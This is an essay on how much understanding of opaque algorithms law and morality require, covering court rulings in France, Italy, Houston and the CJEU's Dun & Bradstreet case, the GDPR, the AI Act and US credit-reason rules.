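Creel and Hellman propose keeping several equally good models and choosing one at random for each decision. They illustrate this with 1,000 job applicants, of whom ten are well qualified. One model accepts nine of the ten but rejects Juan. Another rejects Alice instead. Both are right about 999 people, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If ten employers each choose independently at random between the two, the chance that all of them reject Juan is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The same is true for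 Alice, and no employer loses accuracy.

Randomising between the models helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all reject Juan, he is no better off. Two people with identical files may also get different answers from the same bank, which conflicts with Loi and colleagues' requirement that one rule apply to everyone. That seems a real drawback within one bank, so it might be better for different banks to use different models.

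Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that algorithms affect more people than human deciders do. They reply that a supreme court binds a whole country, and that higher stakes call for more transparency whether the decider is a human or a machine. But Creel and Hellman are concerned with repeated errors about the same person, which a thousand independent loan officers would mostly avoid. Their argument supports using a variety of models, which would help even if nobody could find out why one of them rejects an applicant, so it doesn't establish that any particular degree of understanding is needed.

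### Testing a model and questioning a person

A bank can run its network on thousands of altered files and see which changes affect its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues could observe 5,000 of GPT-4o's choices to find the weights it gave to different features. A loan officer would get bored, remember earlier files and notice that someone was testing her. In this respect an opaque model is easier to examine than a person, so it is fair to require such tests of an algorithm even though nobody could require them of an officer.

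The officer has different advantages. An applicant can tell her something the file omits, challenge her reasoning and perhaps change her mind. If she lies or discriminates, her employer can dismiss her and a court may be able to punish her. Zerilli and colleagues don't think this justifies demanding more transparency from machines. They argue that people need the threat of punishment because greed and spite can tempt them, and that a machine that cannot be tempted does not need it. In their view, penalties only bring people up to the machine's standard.

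A network itself may not need the threat of penalties, but whoever chose to use it does. A bank, for example, may profit from a model that unlawfully turns away costly customers. Penalties also matter to the people the bank has wronged, who want someone to answer for the decision as well as a better decision next time. Having a committee supervise the network is not necessarily enough. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies. A fluent account of a network's output could satisfy a committee just as easily.

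If the bank wants its loan officer to take responsibility, it must give her enough information to judge the score and the authority to overrule it. Someone above her must be able to order further tests and withdraw the network if it fails them. Neither of them needs to be able to follow every calculation. But if ordinary testing would have found an error, the bank cannot escape blame by pointing out that human brains are opaque too.

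## How much understanding the law requires

Legislators and judges have had to decide how much a bank or a public authority must know about an algorithm before acting on its output. Some of their rules require a detailed account of each case, while others require a list of about four factors. The rules are evidence of what institutions have thought necessary and found workable, which may differ from what they owe people.

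### Algorithms that officials must master

France has the strictest rule. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, considered one that let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged it objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so officials might not know which rules it had used in a case.

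The Council upheld the law but accepted much of the objection. It held that officials must master the algorithm, and any changes in it, well enough to explain to the person concerned, intelligibly and in detail, how they applied it to her. They therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

The authority must also tell people that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. It can't rely on the algorithm alone if doing so would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm processes sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. When someone appeals to the authority, officials must reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

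It is less clear whether these rules exclude neural networks. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, so a welfare office that tested and approved each new version could comply with the express ban. But the office would still have to explain each decision in detail. A printout of the weights would be unintelligible, and a list of four factors would not be very detailed. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the sponsors of an amendment with nearly the same wording cited deep learning as an example of what it would exclude. Their note doesn't bind a court, but an interpretable model is the easiest way to satisfy the rule.

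The rule applies only when the algorithm decides alone. An official who weighs an algorithm's score against other evidence need not be able to explain the algorithm in this much detail.

### Knowable algorithms in Italy

In 2015 Italy's education ministry hired tens of thousands of teachers and used an algorithm to assign many of them to posts around the country. Some complained that it had sent them far from home, to kinds of school where they had never taught, while colleagues with weaker claims got the posts they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of these teachers. It thought the results looked illogical, and held that the impossibility of understanding how the algorithm had assigned the posts was by itself enough to invalidate the procedure.

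This counts against the view that good reasons can justify a decision regardless of how the algorithm reached it. If opacity is itself a defect, the ministry could not have fixed it by showing afterwards that each teacher had been given a sensible post.

The court required algorithms to be "knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out who built the algorithm, how they developed it, which data they selected and what priorities it applies. The technical formula must also come with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, so that citizens and judges can read it. In December 2019 the court added that the algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate. It also refused to let software companies plead confidentiality, since they had chosen to supply their products to a public authority.

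It was reasonable to ask the ministry to translate the formula into a legal rule, because its algorithm was supposed to apply published rules about rankings and preferences. A neural network trained on past decisions may not be based on any such rule, so an authority might be unable to use such a network lawfully.

### The Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a score called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The score compared the test results of a teacher's pupils with the results expected from their earlier tests. A software company, SAS, calculated it and kept the code secret even from the district. The district told teachers that it could not correct just one person's score, because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's.

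In May 2017 a federal judge let part of the teachers' case go to trial. They argued that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure that the American constitution guarantees before the state takes away a protected job. The judge pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a typing error to a fault in the code, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to check. In the judge's view, SAS could keep its methods secret, but the district could not then base dismissals on the scores. The parties settled before a trial, and the district agreed not to use scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to verify them.

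The judge rejected a second argument, that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, because the constitution sets a very low standard of rationality. The teachers were therefore entitled to a way of checking their scores, even though the constitution did not require the scores to measure their teaching well.

Their complaint was about secrecy, which is easier to remedy than complexity. If SAS had handed over its code and data, an expert could have recalculated the scores. Recalculating a neural network's score, as in the loan case, may not reveal why the score is bad. American courts have not always required even the disclosure needed to recalculate a score. A year earlier, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had let judges consider a secret score alongside other evidence.

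### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, limits decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

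In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding on its own. Article 22, which lists the binding safeguards, leaves it out, though legislators had considered including it.

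They also relied on Articles 13 and 14, which contain the same phrase about meaningful information and set out what firms must disclose when they obtain someone's data. At that point there is usually no decision to explain, so the phrase must refer to how the system works in general. They inferred that it means the same in Article 15, and that people have only a right to be informed about the system.

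Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why it happened, so the phrase "meaningful information" can require more disclosure after a decision than before it. This seems the better reading, since a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can only guess at the reasons for it.

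Courts were divided as well. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required firms to disclose only the weight each factor carries across all cases. In an earlier credit case, the adviser to the EU's highest court had also wanted the reasons for the individual result. General weights can mislead applicants. If income counts for half of the score on average, an applicant may conclude that she earns too little when the problem was her credit history.

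### Ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the assessment, and the firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that the firm had not told her enough, or had at least failed to explain properly why it could not say more. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, even though the firm had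 given her no new information.

CK sued again, and a second court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He said the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check its answer. She had good reason to check, because her credit was very good according to the information she had received, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

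The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and its result. It based this on the preamble and on the purpose of Article 15, which is mainly to let people give their views on a decision and contest it. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges also compared translations of the regulation. In some, the emphasis is on the information being useful, and in others on its being important or easy to understand. They treated these meanings as complementary.

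A firm must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to someone's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is concise and intelligible enough. The court also cited official guidelines under which a firm need not disclose its full algorithm. So CK is owed a partial explanation, and a complete one would not satisfy her right.

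The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still omit the most important factor, as when a language model's explanation included a debt ratio but left out religion.

Other parts of the ruling reduce this danger. CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the firm used them. A firm that mentioned only the debt ratio would break this rule if religion had also affected the decision. The rule works less well for a language model that reads a whole file. The model processes every sentence, so a list of all the data would not tell the applicant which sentence mattered.

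The words "actually applied" also mean that an explanation must be faithful to the real assessment as well as intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it did not explain how CK came to be refused. The court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described, the firm must explain how it had reached the real one. The firm must give a faithful explanation even if the process is complex.

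CK may have to depend on others to check the explanation she is given. If a firm believes that answering her would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was involved. Leslie similarly proposes giving the affected person a plain account and an expert the technical one. Here, though, the expert checks whether the account is true, which may require much less than understanding the whole model.

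### Credit and the AI Act

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The same court made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The article still doesn't apply if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence.

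Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This is less than an account of how the model works, and the article does not define "main elements".

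It is uncertain when people can first use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that, legislators amended it and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators explained that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late.

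The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender or employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Someone refused a job by an algorithm before then might do better to rely on the GDPR.

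Górski argues that Article 86 will not help loan applicants anyway, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. He thinks the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, provides it for loans. Under the directive, a lender that uses any automated processing to assess a borrower must, on request, clearly explain the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision. The refused applicant could ask for this even if a loan officer had reached her own decision.

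The directive also requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their finances. If the bank told the applicant that her postcode had lowered her score, this explanation might show that the bank had broken the law.

### A short list of reasons

American law requires less than full understanding, and has since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it actually considered. The official commentary on the rules advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

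The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. But it must name the real factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the commentary's example of the age of a car. If a network lowered someone's score for applying on a Tuesday, the lender would have to tell her that the day counted, but not why. Vredenburgh would also want the reason for the rule, as would anyone trying to judge whether the refusal was justified.

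Choosing the principal reasons takes some care even with a simple points system. The commentary accepts two methods. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or those on which she scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

| | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
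|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Repayment record | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Time in job | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 83 | 85 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she falls 20 points short on her repayment record and 15 on income, so her record is listed first. Compared with all applicants, those gaps are reversed, so income is listed first. A notice with four reasons can include both. But in a model with dozens of factors, the two methods could produce lists with different factors, and both would be lawful.

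The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, told lenders in 2022 guidance that they must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated their algorithms are, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also warned lenders that use post hoc explanations to make sure these are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on the official sample form. For example, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops.

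The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, after a change of administration, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on its guidance, because Congress wrote that duty into the Act.

A lender that uses a neural network may find the duty harder to meet than it looks. Hwang and colleagues found that two runs of SHAP can give different top factors for the same refusal, so a lender that reported the factors from the first run would have trouble showing that they were its principal reasons.

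### From legal duties to moral ones

None of these rules requires anyone to follow every calculation in a model. Even the French rule requires only a detailed account of how officials treated one person. This is some evidence against the strict view, because legislators and judges who cared about fair treatment could have demanded complete understanding but required less. Partial explanations are also practical, since American lenders have sent out lists of reasons for decades while still using statistical scoring.

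The rules also require more than a good record. Dun & Bradstreet could not have answered CK by proving that its scores were usually right, and an American lender can't send its error rates in place of reasons. Regulators do license medicines, and many medical AI devices, largely on evidence of how well they perform, but a patient can usually decline a treatment, and CK could not decline her credit score. This difference fits Lazar's view that people are owed explanations mainly where others have power over them.

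However, moral duties can differ from legal ones. Until the 1970s, American lenders could legally refuse a married woman credit in her own name, but doing so still wronged her. Legislators also have to consider trade secrets, the cost of compliance and what a regulator can enforce. They might decide against requiring fuller explanations because of the expense, even if people were morally entitled to them. They might also require explanations that no individual is morally owed, because firms that must give reasons discriminate less.

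The American rule is also old. Congress wrote it with simple scoring systems and human loan officers in mind, so the survival of the short list does not show that a few factors can adequately describe a neural network. The CJEU was interpreting words that legislators had already chosen when it decided what CK was entitled to. Its argument that people cannot contest a decision they don't understand deserves more weight than the result, because it would be a good argument even if no regulation existed.

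### A duty to justify

Górski thinks that explanations of this kind often give people a right in name only, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Technical methods arose to help developers improve their models, whereas a borrower needs something she can act on. He cites experiments in which lawyers read passages with highlighting on the words that had most influenced a model. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument and were unsure how to interpret the highlighting.

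He therefore interprets the right to explanation broadly, to include a legal justification. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant provisions of the law and the contract, and show by argument how they lead to the refusal. He compares the bank to a Polish judge who consults an expert. Judges seldom depart from expert opinions, but a judge who wrote only that the expert had decided the matter would not have justified the judgment. Similarly, a bank can't justify a refusal just by citing a credit agency's score.

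Górski finds some support for this in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. He also reports that Berlin's data protection authority has required firms to justify automated decisions. The directive's wording is fairly weak evidence, because a bank could describe how a score affected its decision without defending the decision.

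His proposal would improve many refusal letters. But suppose the network refused the applicant because of her postcode, and the bank wrote that her debts exceeded 45 percent of her income. If that is true and the limit is sensible, the letter gives a good reason for the refusal. It would still break the rule in CK's case, because it does not describe the principles the bank actually applied. It would also break the American rule, because it names a factor that did not decide the outcome. Existing law does not let a bank replace its explanation with a justification, though the law could require both.

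Górski's practical suggestion comes close to requiring both. He would give a language model the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation methods, have it write the justification, and add logical rules to guard against invented claims. The letter would then depend on whether those methods described the network correctly. He is best read as objecting to sending borrowers raw technical results, not to finding out what the network did.

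### Whether judicial review can cope

Rules about reasons achieve little if courts can't tell whether an authority has followed them. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) considers whether judicial review is adequate for this task. In judicial review, a court asks whether an official had the legal power to make a decision, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and stayed within the range of reasonable decisions. It doesn't normally ask whether her decision was the best one.

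Opacity makes several of these questions harder. British authorities have no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and fairness often require them to. A court also can't easily tell whether officials used a power for its proper purpose if nobody knows what the algorithm relied on. An official who unthinkingly follows a score may have failed to exercise the discretion Parliament gave her. Sales thinks relying on a score can be lawful if she has considered all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. He doubts that current AI is suited to judgements such as whether someone is of good character.

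He proposes that courts consider four questions: whether the inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in actual use, how much weight facts outside the system deserve, and how uncertain the causal connection is between the inputs and the prediction. An authority could answer all four without following every calculation, but error rates alone would not be enough, and neither would a well-written defence of the result.

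Courts distrust reasons that officials give only after a decision is challenged, since even an honest official may tailor her reasons to the challenge. Sales thinks these concerns apply to algorithms too. Yet he would be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions when the authority gave none at the time, because requiring reasons with each decision could slow the system down. He adds that courts should be especially careful if the responsible official can't explain the output herself. This caution is justified because a language model could supply such reasons in seconds, and there would be no record of the official's thinking to contradict them.

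Procedure may be a bigger obstacle than the legal tests. Judicial review normally relies on written evidence, with little disclosure of documents and no cross-examination. But people challenging an algorithm may need experts, design documents and confidential access to code. They must usually bring a claim within three months, although bias may become visible only after the system has decided many cases. Sales suggests that courts extend the deadline where necessary, hear similar cases together, and expect authorities to disclose how a system works before a claim begins.

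Sales's most useful suggestion, on the burden of proof, is that where there are signs of a general fault, the authority should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the authority has the information. A claimant could then challenge the model without understanding it, and an authority that didn't understand it either would risk losing the case. Sales leaves the courts to decide case by case what explanation is adequate.

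A ruling that one automated decision was unlawful may not help others much, even though the same fault may have affected thousands of people over several years. Judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos results, but Sales notes that it is hard to find a case in which they ordered a remedy they actually expected to cause chaos. He expects courts to look for orders that do justice to the claimant and give the authority time to repair a generally effective system. Until the authority repairs it, the system may keep making the same mistake about people who have not sued.
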